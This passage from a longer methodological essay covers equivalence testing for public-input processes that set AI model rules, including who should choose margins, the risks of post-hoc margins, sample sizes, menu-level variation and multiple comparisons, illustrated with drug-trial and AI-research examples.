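| Developer | Which decisions depend on the result | The rules it has already published look robust | An unwelcome public result looks unreliable |
| Convener | How participants respond to menus | Its method looks dependable | A larger follow-up study looks necessary |
| Independent statisticians | What a sample of a given size can show | The client hopes for a positive finding | Strictness looks rigorous and costs them nothing |
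| Regulator | How other companies treated similar rules | Fewer disputes with companies | It gets the blame if a harmful change slips through |
| Participants | Which changes they would mind | The exercise they gave their time to counts | A rule that protects them is harder to alter unnoticed |

In drug trials, the company nearly always gains from a wide margin, so a regulator mainly has to watch for margins that are too wide. An AI developer might also want one that is too narrow, as in the earlier example of a 1-point margin, so choosing the smallest proposed margin is not a safeguard.

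The developer still has to contribute, since only its staff know the adoption rule and how many conversations a change would affect. It could publish both and let someone else choose the margin. The convener is well placed to use this information to propose one. In Anthropic's constitution project, the Collective Intelligence Project screened statements using criteria fixed beforehand, and it could have included a margin in the same document.

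Statisticians can check the calculation and say whether the study is large enough, but they can't say how large a loss is worth accepting. One trial that Campbell and Gustafson discuss compared two drugs for an eye disease, bevacizumab and the far more expensive ranibizumab, with a margin of 5 letters on an eye chart. Before the results came out, some critics called the margin generous, and many doctors were already prescribing bevacizumab because of its price. Statistical expertise could not have settled whether the saving justified the risk of slightly worse sight.

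Public input on AI has no counterpart to the FDA. If one existed, it probably couldn't set a single margin for every rule. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote in its older guideline on margins that no rule could cover all clinical situations. A regulator could more easily require developers to declare and justify their margins, then publish the ones it accepted. Precedents would help, as they do in medicine, where the EMA advises companies to cite earlier trials in which experts judged a difference clinically irrelevant.

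The EMA also recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially where clinical evidence is sparse. A convener could similarly consult a panel of, say, 40 people drawn from the same public as the participants. Before anyone votes on the rules, the convener would show the panel which rules would change if another menu moved support by 2, 4 or 8 points, and ask each person for the largest shift they would accept. Suppose 8 people accept up to 2 points, 14 up to 4 and 18 up to 8. All 40 would accept a margin of 2 points, 32 would accept 4 and 18 would accept 8. Requiring a majority would set the margin at 4 points, and requiring nine-tenths of the panel would set it at 2. The convener has to announce the required share before asking the panel, because otherwise it could see the answers and pick the share that gives the margin it wants.

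### OpenAI's 2025 exercise

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a process in which OpenAI, the developer, held nearly all of this authority. As in the *CoVal* study, about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked chatbot responses to value-sensitive prompts. Each participant received 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each, and explained the rankings. OpenAI generated three of the responses to reflect different views, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

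OpenAI compared these preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, by having a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that people largely agreed with the Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

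Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Staff reviewed every proposal internally, weighing participants' preferences against safety policy, product plans already under way and risks that the survey couldn't measure. OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside. It did not check the final proposals with participants. It also said it would be less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, especially at the platform level, where OpenAI's own rules outrank instructions from businesses and users.

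The account gives no margin, although one would have helped in at least two places. OpenAI acknowledges that the choice of model affects how the Spec is interpreted. Without a margin, readers can't tell whether the company would still have concluded that people largely agreed if another model had produced 74% agreement instead of 80%. A margin would also have shown outsiders how much a proposed change had to improve agreement before it was worth making.

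It makes sense to change rules at the top of the hierarchy more slowly, because mistakes there affect more people. But "less likely" doesn't specify how much public support a change needs. If a popular proposal fails, nobody outside the company can tell whether public support was too weak or whether staff would have rejected it at any level of support. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. Publishing the threshold in advance would improve the process with fairly little effort.

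### A committee of developers and citizens

In *Living constitutions* (November 2026), Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues proposed that developers and citizens share authority over the constitutions of publicly backed national models, with Denmark as the example. Citizens would propose provisions and dispute existing ones, and a joint committee would decide. Beltoft and colleagues ask which changes are routine and which are fundamental revisions "requiring a higher threshold", but they don't answer or suggest a threshold.

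The researchers simulated how well such a committee would resist people trying to sabotage the constitution. In the basic version, 25 of the 50 seats went to developers and 25 to citizens drawn at random from a population of 1,000. The process counted as resistant if at least 95% of runs ended with no more than a tenth of the provisions harmful. It met that standard until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert harmful provisions. Even this test of a decision procedure therefore depended on thresholds that the researchers chose.

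When at least three-quarters of citizens were acting in bad faith, the median share of harmless provisions rose from zero with developers holding a quarter of the seats to 58% with half and about 100% with three-quarters. But the simulation assumed that no developer acts in bad faith, so these results don't show that developer seats would protect a decision in which the developer has an interest, as it often does in the choice of a margin. Beltoft and colleagues also note that a larger developer share leaves citizens with less real power.

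The constitution's way of handling disagreement would work well for margins. When a dispute persists after informed discussion and reflects the views of a particular group, the constitution would record the minority's wording alongside the main text. A panel could likewise set a margin of 4 points and record that people affected by a rule wanted 2. The convener would then test the results against both margins, so readers would learn whether the results met the group's stricter one.

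Someone still has to decide who sits on the panel and how it votes. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs a participatory procedure makes value judgments that nobody has democratically authorized. This problem can't be fully solved, but it is smaller if the designer doesn't benefit from the result.

A reasonable division of labor would be for the developer to publish its adoption rule, the convener to work out which decisions would change at each margin, and a panel of participants to choose among the options. An independent statistician would then check that the study could meet the chosen margin. Someone with no stake in the result should approve the margin before data collection. A journal could do this until a regulator exists. Campbell and Gustafson have proposed a publication policy under which editors and reviewers assess the margin before a study starts, because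 researchers who want to publish are poor judges of their own margins.

### What goes wrong when the margin comes after the data

Campbell and Gustafson start with an extreme case in which researchers find a 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.5 and then set the margin at 0.51. The result passes, and so would any other, because the researchers can always choose a margin slightly beyond the end of the interval.

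Widening the margin by even a few points after seeing the votes can make a false finding of equivalence much more likely. Suppose a developer would act on any difference above 5 points, the true difference is 6, and 1,000 people judge each menu. With the margin fixed at 5, the study has less than a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that the difference is too small to matter. If the organizer is willing to widen the margin to 8 points after seeing the votes, that chance rises to about 23%, and if they are willing to go to 10, it rises to about 57%. This can happen without dishonesty, because a reason for choosing 8 points may seem more persuasive after the study has failed to show equivalence at 5.

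Researchers can keep their margin even when a wider one would let the result pass. *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) compared AI agents that start fixing software immediately with agents that plan first, using a margin of 10 points for the main comparison. When computing resources were tight, planning first lowered the success rate by about 10 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −20 to 0. The paper reported that the equivalence test had failed, although the same data would have passed with a margin of 21 points.

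According to Campbell and Gustafson, a test's validity depends on the margin being independent of the data. Fixing the margin early guarantees this, but a margin chosen late can also be independent if it comes from another source. In one trial of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, the company tried to show that one treatment was better than the other, failed, and had not set a non-inferiority margin. The FDA's statistical reviewer applied the standard margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points on a measure of long-term blood sugar. The upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3, and the agency accepted the claim of non-inferiority. By contrast, researchers comparing three-day and five-day steroid courses for children with asthma chose a margin of 0.20 on a symptom score afterwards, so readers had to trust that the results hadn't influenced the choice.

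There is no standard margin for public input, but a convener could ask a panel that hasn't seen the results to set one. This could produce a credible margin even after the exercise is finished, provided the panel's information doesn't reveal the votes. A pilot may also inform the margin, as long as its votes aren't counted again in the main comparison.

Narrowing a margin after seeing the results seems harmless, and European regulators have allowed it. Campbell and Gustafson quote a 2001 example in which the declared limits are 0.80 to 1.25 and a drug's interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15. The company may claim the tighter range. If the interval had run from 0.75 to 1.20, the company could not have widened the limits to fit it.

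Campbell and Gustafson worry that this advice rewards anyone who declares the widest margin others will accept and then shrinks it. The narrower claim would also be hard to replicate. With support of 62% and 59%, the smallest passing margin is about 6.6 points. If the true difference is 3 points, a repeat of the comparison with new participants would meet that margin only about half the time. The EMA asks companies that plan to draw conclusions at several margins to specify the procedure in advance, because otherwise the chance of error can grow when a trial also tests secondary outcomes.

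A margin sometimes has to change after the convener has fixed it. A developer might raise its adoption requirement from 60 to 65%, for example, which would leave the margin based on the wrong requirement. The change is legitimate if nobody involved has seen the votes, and a dated public record can show that. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, the study of language models used as graders, logged 17 amendments to its plans, each made before the researchers saw the results it affected.

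### The claim that remains without a margin

An organizer who never declared a margin can still report the confidence interval, or state the smallest difference that the data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, published in October 2026, reports such bounds without declaring equivalence. One experiment tested whether older and newer versions of a grading model would score research proposals more alike if both received the same facts. The facts narrowed the gap by 0.060 standard deviations, and the data excluded an effect of 0.143 or more. Another comparison, based on only 20 proposals, excluded effects of 0.262 or more, and the researchers note that effects of 0.10 to 0.25 remain possible.

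For the two menus with 62% and 59% support, the corresponding statement would be that the data exclude a difference of more than 6.6 points.

*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* makes the stronger claim that researchers should generally report such a bound instead of testing a fixed margin. If the harm from a changed menu grows with the size of the difference, a decision maker can work out the harm at 6.6 points and be 95% confident that the actual harm is no greater. A pass at a 7-point margin gives less information, and a failure at a 5-point margin gives hardly any. But researchers have to fix the confidence level in advance. If they compare ordinary bounds at 90, 95 and 99% and then pick a convenient one, they lose the guarantee and would need the e-value tests described earlier.

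According to the paper, a fixed margin does suit a decision that depends only on whether the difference exceeds one number. Some public-input decisions are close to this, such as whether to adopt a single rule that needs 60% support. When a developer is considering ten rules with different levels of support, each further shift in support may change another decision, so the bound is more useful than a fixed margin.

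The bound doesn't justify saying that the menu made no material difference, because nobody has said how large a difference would be material. But the organizer could still ask a panel that knows nothing about the votes to decide that.

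## Running the test on public-input data

After fixing the margin, the organizer decides who sees which menu, how many menus each generator writes, and how many rules and generators the claim covers. These choices determine the standard error, and so whether the study has a realistic chance of showing equivalence within the margin. The methods below come from psychology, brain imaging, product testing and model evaluation. The public-input examples are hypothetical.

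### The same people or separate groups

In the simplest design, the organizer assigns each participant to one menu at random. If *n* people judge a rule on each menu and support is *p*₁ on the first and *p*₂ on the second, the variance of the difference (the square of its standard error) is

SE² = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*

When the two shares are close, this is roughly 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

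The organizer could instead ask the same *n* people to judge the rule twice, once on each menu. Their two answers will usually be correlated, and Lakens gives a formula that subtracts the correlation from the variance. For yes-or-no answers there is a simpler version, which uses churn. If *c* is the share of people who change their answer in either direction and *d* is the observed difference in support, then

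SE² = (*c* − *d*²)/*n*

Suppose 1,000 people judge a rule on both menus. Support is 62% on the first and 59% on the second, because 8% of people withdrew their support and 5% added it. Churn is therefore 13%, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the 90% interval runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points, which is within a 5-point margin. Two separate samples of 1,000 with the same shares gave an interval from −0.6 to 6.6 points, which is not within the margin, even though they used twice as many people.

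Using the same questions for both models can greatly reduce the number needed when answers rarely change. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared models compressed to make them cheaper to run with their originals. Across 1,707 comparisons, the median churn was 12%, and using the same questions cut the number needed to about a quarter. Churn mattered more than the difficulty of the questions. MMLU, a general-knowledge test, needed almost three times as many questions as GPQA, a harder science test, because compression changed which questions the models got right about three times as often on MMLU.

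Unlike models in separate runs, people remember their earlier answers, so a participant who supported a rule ten minutes ago may support it again to be consistent, whatever the second menu contains. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, recommend using the same participants in both conditions when statistical power is the main concern, but warn about carryover and about participants guessing the study's purpose. Carryover is especially harmful in an equivalence test because it reduces both the observed difference and the churn, making the menus look more alike and the interval more precise than they are.

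Real public-input exercises also usually show each person one menu, so the better default is to use separate groups for votes and identical prompts for comparing trained models. An organizer who can recruit only one group should randomize the order of the menus and analyze the first-round answers separately, since no earlier menu has influenced them.

### How many people each menu needs

A study's power is its chance of passing if the claim is true. For separate groups and a true difference of zero, the number of people needed on each menu for 80% power is

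*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *m* is the margin. The 1.645 limits the error rate of each one-sided test to 5%. The 1.282 comes from the 20% chance of failing, which Lakens's formula splits into 10% at each end of the margin because a study can fail at either end. A normally distributed result exceeds 1.282 standard errors 10% of the time.

At 60% support, the formula gives about 412 people per menu for a margin of 10 points, 1,645 for 5 points and 10,280 for 2 points. Halving the margin quadruples the required sample. If the same people judge both menus, *c* replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*) in the formula. With 13% churn, a 5-point margin then takes about 450 people in total, compared with 3,290 in separate groups.

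If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires a value of 1.282, but it is easy to use 0.842 by mistake because that is the usual figure for 80% power in one-sided tests. Singh uses 0.842 in the tables and reports 80% power. The study then has a 20% chance of failing at each end of the equivalence range, so its power is only about 60%. For one comparison, Singh gives a requirement of 2,730 questions, but 80% power requires about 3,780.

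The figure of 0.842 is correct for a non-inferiority test, which can fail in only one direction. At 60% support, ruling out a fall of 5 points takes about 1,190 people per menu. The same figure is close enough for an equivalence test if the organizer expects a real difference, because nearly all the failures then happen at the nearer end of the margin. In that case, *m* in the formula becomes the distance from the expected difference to the margin. If the true difference is 2 points and the margin is 5, that distance is 3 and the study needs about 3,300 people per menu, twice as many as for a true difference of zero. As Singh points out, the requirement grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. Two menus will rarely produce exactly the same support, so it is safer to plan for a small difference.

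### One menu or several from each generator

These sample sizes are enough if the claim concerns two particular menus, as when a developer has two finished questionnaires and wants to know whether it matters which one it uses. A claim about generators is broader because it also covers menus that nobody has tested or even written. Examples are the claims that a language model's menus give the same results as a research team's, or that other seed statements would have led to the same constitution.

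Psychologists have the same problem with words, faces and other stimuli. Judd and colleagues give the example of a study comparing two therapies for depression. Patients respond differently and therapists differ in skill, and the researchers want a conclusion that also holds for other therapists. If they ignore differences between therapists in the analysis, they may credit a therapy with an effect that came from a few good therapists. In a public-input study, the generators correspond to the therapies, the menus to the therapists and the participants to the patients.

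The mistake is common. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and found that 63 drew conclusions about a wider class of stimuli than the ones they used. The standard analysis ignored differences between stimuli, which inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200% in most of the reanalyzed datasets.

If an analysis ignores variation between stimuli, recruiting more participants makes the problem worse. In simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, allowing for it reduced the standardized effect by 17% with 16 people and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 people and 16 stimuli. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), the false positive rate can rise as high as 100% as participants are added.

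Those studies made the error of reporting differences that might not appear with other stimuli. In an equivalence test, the same falsely narrow interval leads to a claim of equivalence instead. Suppose an organizer tests one menu from each generator on a very large number of people and ignores variation between menus. The interval shrinks almost to a point, so the test passes whenever the results for those two menus differ by less than the margin. If the generators themselves differ by exactly the margin, the test can pass almost half the time instead of the intended 5%.

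The compression methods GPTQ and AWQ each use a sample of text to decide how to compress a model. Singh ran both methods on the same five random samples, with two tests on each of four models. In five of the eight comparisons, which method scored higher depended on the sample. Someone who had tried only one sample could have reported either method as better, much as an organizer with one menu per generator could report either generator as more favorable to a rule.

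The remedy is to have each generator write several menus, give each menu to different people, and treat each menu's level of support as a single data point. With *k* menus per generator and *n* people per menu, the variance of the difference between generators is

SE² = 2 × (σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / *k*

Here σ is the between-menu variation, the standard deviation that would remain if everyone in the population judged every menu. Recruiting more people per menu reduces only the second term in the parentheses, while writing more menus reduces both. Judd and colleagues show that with a fixed number of stimuli, power levels off below 100%, sometimes far below, however many people take part. They cite one area of research in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

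The organizer can also reduce σ by making the menus more alike, for example by requiring 20 statements on the same list of topics. Judd and colleagues note that this kind of restriction limits the conclusion to stimuli prepared in the same way. If a language model writes all its menus in one session and copies its earlier ones, the measured variation will be too small. Each menu should therefore come from a fresh session, and nobody should hand-pick the results.

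Analysis by menu also helps on platforms such as Polis, where participants vote on one another's statements. People in the same conversation influence what the others see, so their votes are not independent even if the seed statements are fixed. If every menu has its own conversation, treating each conversation as one data point accounts for this dependence. It can't separate variation due to the menu from variation due to the course of the conversation unless the organizer runs some menus more than once.

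Random assignment has to cover all the menus at once. If the research team's menus run in March and the language model's in June, the effect of any AI news in between becomes part of the measured difference between generators. When menus end up with very different numbers of participants, a mixed model, which estimates variation between people and between menus together, is better than simply comparing menu averages. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* is a tutorial on this kind of analysis.

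### One rule or many

Most organizers will want to compare more than one rule. This usually requires a correction, because each test adds another chance of a false result. The correction depends on what the organizer will claim.

If the claim is that the menus agree on every rule, every rule has to pass its test, and no correction for multiple comparisons is needed. Suppose a study covers ten rules and one of them truly differs by more than its margin. The organizer can wrongly declare all ten equivalent only if that rule passes, which happens at most 5% of the time regardless of the other nine results. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, prove this for product experiments at the music service Spotify. In those experiments, a change must not worsen any of several "guardrail" measures, such as minutes of podcast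 listening, by more than a margin. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) adds that when every test must pass, the actual error rate is generally lower than the stated one. If two rules both differ by exactly the margin and their results are independent, both will pass only 0.25% of the time.

Passing becomes harder, though, as it does with separate tests for affected groups. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore correct the power instead of the error rate. They divide the acceptable chance of failure among the tests, so 80% overall power across ten rules allows each rule only a 2% chance of failing. The table applies this to separate groups, assuming a 5-point margin, support near 60% and no true difference.

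| Rules that must all pass | Chance that all pass if each has 80% power | Power needed for each rule | People per menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1,645 |
| 3 | 51% | 93.3% | 2,324 |
| 10 | 11% | 98% | 3,028 |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 3,421 |

Going from one rule to 20 roughly doubles the required sample, a smaller increase than the second column might suggest. That column assumes independent results. In practice, the same participants judge all the rules, so the results will be related and the chance that all pass will often be higher. The sample sizes in the last column are sufficient either way.

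An organizer might instead report which individual rules are equivalent, such as "12 of the 20 rules were unaffected by the menu." Each of those 12 claims could be wrong. If all 20 rules truly differed by exactly the margin and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the test would be 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the organizer can divide the error rate by 20 and use a 99.5% interval for each rule instead of a 90% one. Schultzberg and colleagues warn that a correction designed for one decision rule is usually wrong for another, so the organizer has to write down the intended claim before choosing the correction.

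Spotify's decision rule includes two other kinds of test that public-input studies could borrow. One checks for any deterioration, even in measures that also have a margin, so it can detect a real change that falls within the margin. An organizer needs to say in advance whether such a result counts as a pass.

The other check is whether the experiment itself worked. Suppose the organizer assigns 1,200 people to each of two menus, and 1,180 finish the first but only 1,050 finish the second. That gap is about ten times its standard error, far too large to be due to chance. The second menu may have driven away people with particular views, which would make the two groups no longer comparable. If this check fails, the organizer should not claim equivalence, however narrow the interval. A check can also fail by chance, and that risk counts toward the acceptable 20% chance of failure.

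### More than two generators

A research team, a panel of citizens and two language models are four generators, which make six pairs to compare. Researchers can claim that all four give the same result only if every pair passes the test. As with multiple rules, the error rate therefore needs no correction, but the study needs about two-thirds more menus per generator than a comparison of two generators to keep its 80% power.

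The largest of several observed gaps tends to be large even when the generators are identical. If the standard error of the gap between each pair is 2.5 points, the largest observed gap among four identical generators will average 3.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for two.

An organizer may want to compare each new generator only with an established one, such as the research team, which leaves three comparisons instead of six. Two generators can each match the team but not each other, as can happen with generic drugs, so the claim covers only those three pairs. Testing all six pairs and announcing equivalence for the closest one without a correction would be wrong, because it gives six chances to make a false claim.

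### When to use the bootstrap

Support shares have simple formulas for the standard error, but group-aware consensus, lists of principles and the overlap between lists do not. For these an organizer can use the bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by repeatedly resampling the data:

1. For each generator, draw menus at random from those in the study, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before.
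2. Within each chosen menu, draw participants in the same way.
3. Recalculate the outcome from the beginning, including the opinion groups and the cut-off.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

That range is the 90% interval to compare with the margin. Much software reports a 95% interval by default. Singh gives a 95% interval of −2.24 to 1.34 points for a comparison with a 2-point margin, but reports no verdict because the equivalence test doesn't use that interval.

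People are most likely to skip the first step. Singh resampled the test questions 2,000 times to see how often the ranking of the two compression methods would reverse. For one model on a set of mathematics problems, it reversed in only 2.2% of the resamples, but it also reversed when Singh changed the sample of text used for compression. Resampling questions can't measure variation from other sources, just as resampling participants can't measure variation between menus.

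With few menus, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. For averages from eight menus per generator, it is about 13% narrower than the standard interval, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating variation from so little data. The standard interval is therefore better whenever the organizer can calculate the outcome separately for each menu, as with a shared statement's support or group-aware consensus. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities such as the overlap between two generators' lists, where eight menus per generator form 64 pairs of lists that are not independent. It becomes more dependable with 20 or more menus per generator.

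### A worked comparison of two generators

Suppose a developer has always had a research team write its menus and wants to know whether menus written by a language model would give the same results. The team and the model each write eight menus. The organizer adds the same three rules to all 16 menus, randomly assigns 300 people to each menu, and calculates support for each of the three rules on each menu. That makes 2,400 people for each set of eight menus and 4,800 in all.

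The organizer derives the margins from the developer's decisions. The developer adopts ordinary rules with at least 60% support. A pilot found 70% support for a rule about a friendly tone and 65% for a rule about political balance, so their margins are 10 and 5 points. The third rule, which requires the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, had 91% support. The developer has said it will allow exceptions to this rule if support falls below 88%, so its margin is a fall of 3 points. This margin is one-sided because the developer is worried only about weaker support for refusing.

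The calculation for the political-balance rule goes as follows. Support averages 64% on the research team's menus and 62% on the language model's, a difference of 2 points. Within each generator, the eight results have a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the difference is

SE = 5 × √(2/8) = 2.5 points

Estimating two averages from 16 menus leaves 14 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 90% interval is 1.761 instead of 1.645. The interval therefore extends 4.4 points on either side of the difference, from −2.4 to 6.4. The table gives the results for all three rules, where each difference is the team's support minus the model's.

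| Rule | Research team | Language model | Spread between menus | 90% interval (points) | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | 71.0% | 68.5% | 5 points | −1.9 to 6.9 | 10 points | Equivalent |
| Political balance | 64% | 62% | 5 points | −2.4 to 6.4 | 5 points | Inconclusive |
| Refusing help with weapons | 91% | 86% | 2.5 points | 2.8 to 7.2 | Fall of 3 points | Fails |

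Since all three rules had to pass, the organizer can't claim that the language model's menus give the same results, but it can report that the tone rule met its margin. To make a separate claim about each rule, it would need the stricter interval described earlier. The tone rule would still pass, with an interval from −3.4 to 8.4.

The refusal rule failed the test, but this does not quite prove that the language model's menus lowered support by more than the limit of 3 points. The menus clearly lowered support, because the interval excludes zero, and the fall may be as large as 7.2 points. However, the 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 7.7, so it includes some falls smaller than 3 points. Isager and Fitzgerald use this wider interval to decide whether an effect exceeds the limit, because testing for a meaningful rise and a meaningful fall at once gives two chances of a false alarm.

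With a single margin of 10 points, all three rules would have passed, since none of the intervals goes beyond 7.2 points. The developer would have concluded that it could safely change generators, even though support for the refusal rule averaged 86% on the new menus, below the 88% at which it had promised to act.

### Why more participants would not settle it

The political-balance result is also the easiest to get wrong. An analyst who pooled each generator's 2,400 participants into one sample across menus would calculate a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval from −0.3 to 4.3. Because that interval is inside the 5-point margin, the analyst would declare the generators equivalent, even though the same votes were inconclusive when analyzed by menu. If the true difference were exactly 5 points, the analyst would wrongly declare equivalence about 18% of the time instead of 5%.

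Recruiting more people to judge the same eight menus would help only a little. Chance differences among 300 participants would alone produce a spread of about 2.8 points, and variation between menus would alone produce about 4.15. Together they produce the 5-point spread. Even with unlimited participants, the interval would extend about 3.7 points on either side of the difference, instead of 4.4.

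Spreading the same people over more menus works better. Only the design varies in the table; the 2-point difference and the between-menu variation stay the same.

| Menus per generator | People per menu | Half-width (points) | 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 | 12.8 | −10.8 to 14.8 |
| 4 | 600 | 6.3 | −4.3 to 8.3 |
| 8 | 300 | 4.4 | −2.4 to 6.4 |
| 8 | Unlimited | 3.7 | −1.7 to 5.7 |
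| 16 | 150 | 3.4 | −1.4 to 5.4 |
| 30 | 80 | 2.9 | −0.9 to 4.9 |

Sixteen menus with 150 people each give a narrower interval than eight menus with unlimited people, and 30 menus with 80 people each would just meet the 5-point margin. Westfall and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which every participant sees a unique set of stimuli and the ordinary analysis becomes correct. If each of the 2,400 people had seen a different menu, the interval from −0.3 to 4.3 would have been correct.

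This design is practical for testing how the surrounding menu affects a few shared rules, because a language model can write thousands of menus at little cost, more than a research team could write. The design can't produce a winning statement or a group-aware ranking, because those require many people to vote on the same statements. For those outcomes, the organizer has to balance having more menus against having enough voters for each one.

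The organizer could have found the problem before collecting any votes. With eight menus of 300 people and a spread of 5 points, the political-balance rule had only about a one-in-five chance of meeting its margin even if the generators were identical. Reaching 80% power would have taken about 18 menus per generator, or about 35 if the true difference was 2 points. A pilot with a few menus from each generator gives a rough estimate of the spread, which the organizer can use to decide whether to pay for more menus or drop the claim.

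If the organizer adds menus after an inconclusive result and tests again, it has two chances to find equivalence. The plan should account for this in advance. For example, using 95% intervals at both stages keeps the total chance of a false claim of equivalence at or below 5%.

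## How a loose margin makes an unstable result look stable

A result can pass an equivalence test and still depend heavily on the menu. In the comparison of two generators, all three rules would have passed under a single 10-point margin, and pooling participants across menus gave a false pass even at 5 points. Choosing the margin after seeing the data can also produce a false pass. Organizers who avoid these mistakes can still make six others, most of which leave signs in the published numbers.

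### Margins wider than any plausible difference

In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, the study of five ways to route text inside a language model, half of the pairs of designs passed the equivalence test at a margin of 0.02, and all of them passed at 0.03. The largest difference between any two designs was 0.023, so only noise could have made a pair fail at 0.03.

One pair barely passed, with a 90% interval that ended at −0.030, the edge of the margin. The researchers then reran the analysis to account for similarity between neighboring pieces of test text, and one version gave an interval ending at −0.031. The paper still lists the pair as equivalent, although the pair fails the paper's own rule.

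One further design used random reference points for routing and never adjusted them during training. Based on the published scores, its prediction error was about 0.032 higher than that of the best of the five designs. Under the even looser margin of 0.05, random routing would probably have counted as equivalent to the best trained routing.

Equivalence on prediction error also didn't carry over to other tests. Three of the designs were compared on three standard language tests, with a margin of 2 percentage points, and only one of the nine comparisons passed the equivalence test. The design with the lowest prediction error scored worst on two of the language tests. The models were small and scored close to chance, so these results are weak evidence of real differences, but they don't support a general claim that the designs are interchangeable.

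In public input, a loose margin is most likely to make a result look stable when the rule is popular. Huang and colleagues report that for half of the statements in the Anthropic project, the shares of people agreeing and disagreeing were at least 75 percentage points apart. Suppose 94% of people support a rule on the first menu. Support can't rise by more than 6 points on another menu, and few menus would lower it by 10, so with a 10-point margin the rule will pass for almost any second menu.

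If every comparison passes, including any that should fail, the margin is probably too wide. Before collecting votes, an organizer can write down for each rule the largest shift that a badly written menu could plausibly cause. A rule whose margin exceeds that shift shouldn't count toward a claim such as "18 of 20 rules were unaffected."

### Margins as large as the effect in dispute

*The Deterministic Horizon* investigated why language models fail at long chains of exact steps, such as sorting a list by repeated swaps. Models might lose track of the steps, or they might be able to track them but prefer short answers. When models were encouraged to reason longer, their accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. The researchers used a margin of 5 points and declared this equivalent to no change.

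An appendix acknowledges that the 5-point margin is as large as the gain from further training that the paper treats as evidence for the first explanation, so the test could pass even if an effect of almost that size existed. Telling the models the correct number of steps raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 points, and the smaller of these gains would also have counted as negligible under a 5-point margin. The paper's theory predicted a gain of less than 2 points from encouragement, so a 2-point margin would have been more informative.

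Suppose critics say that a research team's seed statements raised support for a rule by about 5 points. The team runs a study with 10,000 people per menu and a 5-point margin. If the seeds really raised support by 4 points, the study would still pass about 42% of the time, and the team could announce that the critics were wrong. With a margin of 2.5 points, it would almost never pass. The organizer should write down the disputed effect next to the margin and set the margin to at most half that effect.

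### Margins that widen with noise

Some organizers may express the margin as a multiple of the spread in their data. Suppose the margin is three standard errors of the difference. If the menus make no difference, the study has an 82% chance of passing whatever its size, because a smaller study gets a wider margin. With support near 60%, the margin is 6.6 points for 1,000 people per menu and 20.8 points for 100 people per menu. In the smaller study, an observed gap of 9 points would count as no difference.

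Someone might cite drug regulation as a precedent for widening the margin. A drug is considered highly variable if its level in the same person varies by more than 30% from one dose to the next. Two identical products can then fail the usual limits of 80 to 125% unless the company recruits a very large number of volunteers. The European Medicines Agency therefore lets companies widen the limits for the drug's peak level as the measured variability rises. At 40% variability the limits are 74.62 to 134.02%, and from 50% upward they stay at 69.84 to 143.19%.

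The agency allows the widening only if the company plans it in advance and justifies treating a larger difference in peak level as clinically irrelevant. The company must also give volunteers the original drug more than once, to show that the variation comes from the drug and not from a few unusual people. The observed ratio of the two products' peak levels must still lie between 80% and 125%.

An organizer would have to match these conditions. Patients on a highly variable drug already experience large swings from dose to dose, so a slightly different product adds little variation. The closest parallel in public input is variation between menus that a developer has used for years. If support for a rule has always moved by 5 points from one of these menus to the next, the developer can argue that it already accepts such shifts. But the developer may never have noticed them, and it can't easily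 claim to accept them if a 5-point shift would have changed a decision.

Sampling error doesn't justify a loose margin, because more participants would reduce it. A reader can spot a margin based on sampling error by converting it into percentage points and asking whether it would have been smaller in a larger study. The organizer can prevent the problem by setting the margin in percentage points before deciding how many people to recruit.

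### Averages in which opposite changes cancel

Suppose a new menu raises support for ten rules by 8 points each and lowers it for ten others by 8 points each. The average change is zero, so a test on the average will pass at almost any margin. But the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, is 8 points, while chance alone would produce about 1.7 points with 1,000 people per menu.

Changes in opposite directions on different kinds of item can also cancel out in the average. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, an older and a newer version of the Gemma language model graded the same research proposals. The newer version was stricter by 0.11 standard deviations on average, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.26. On those figures, the two versions would have counted as equivalent at a margin of 0.25. But the newer version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals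 that human reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the best third.

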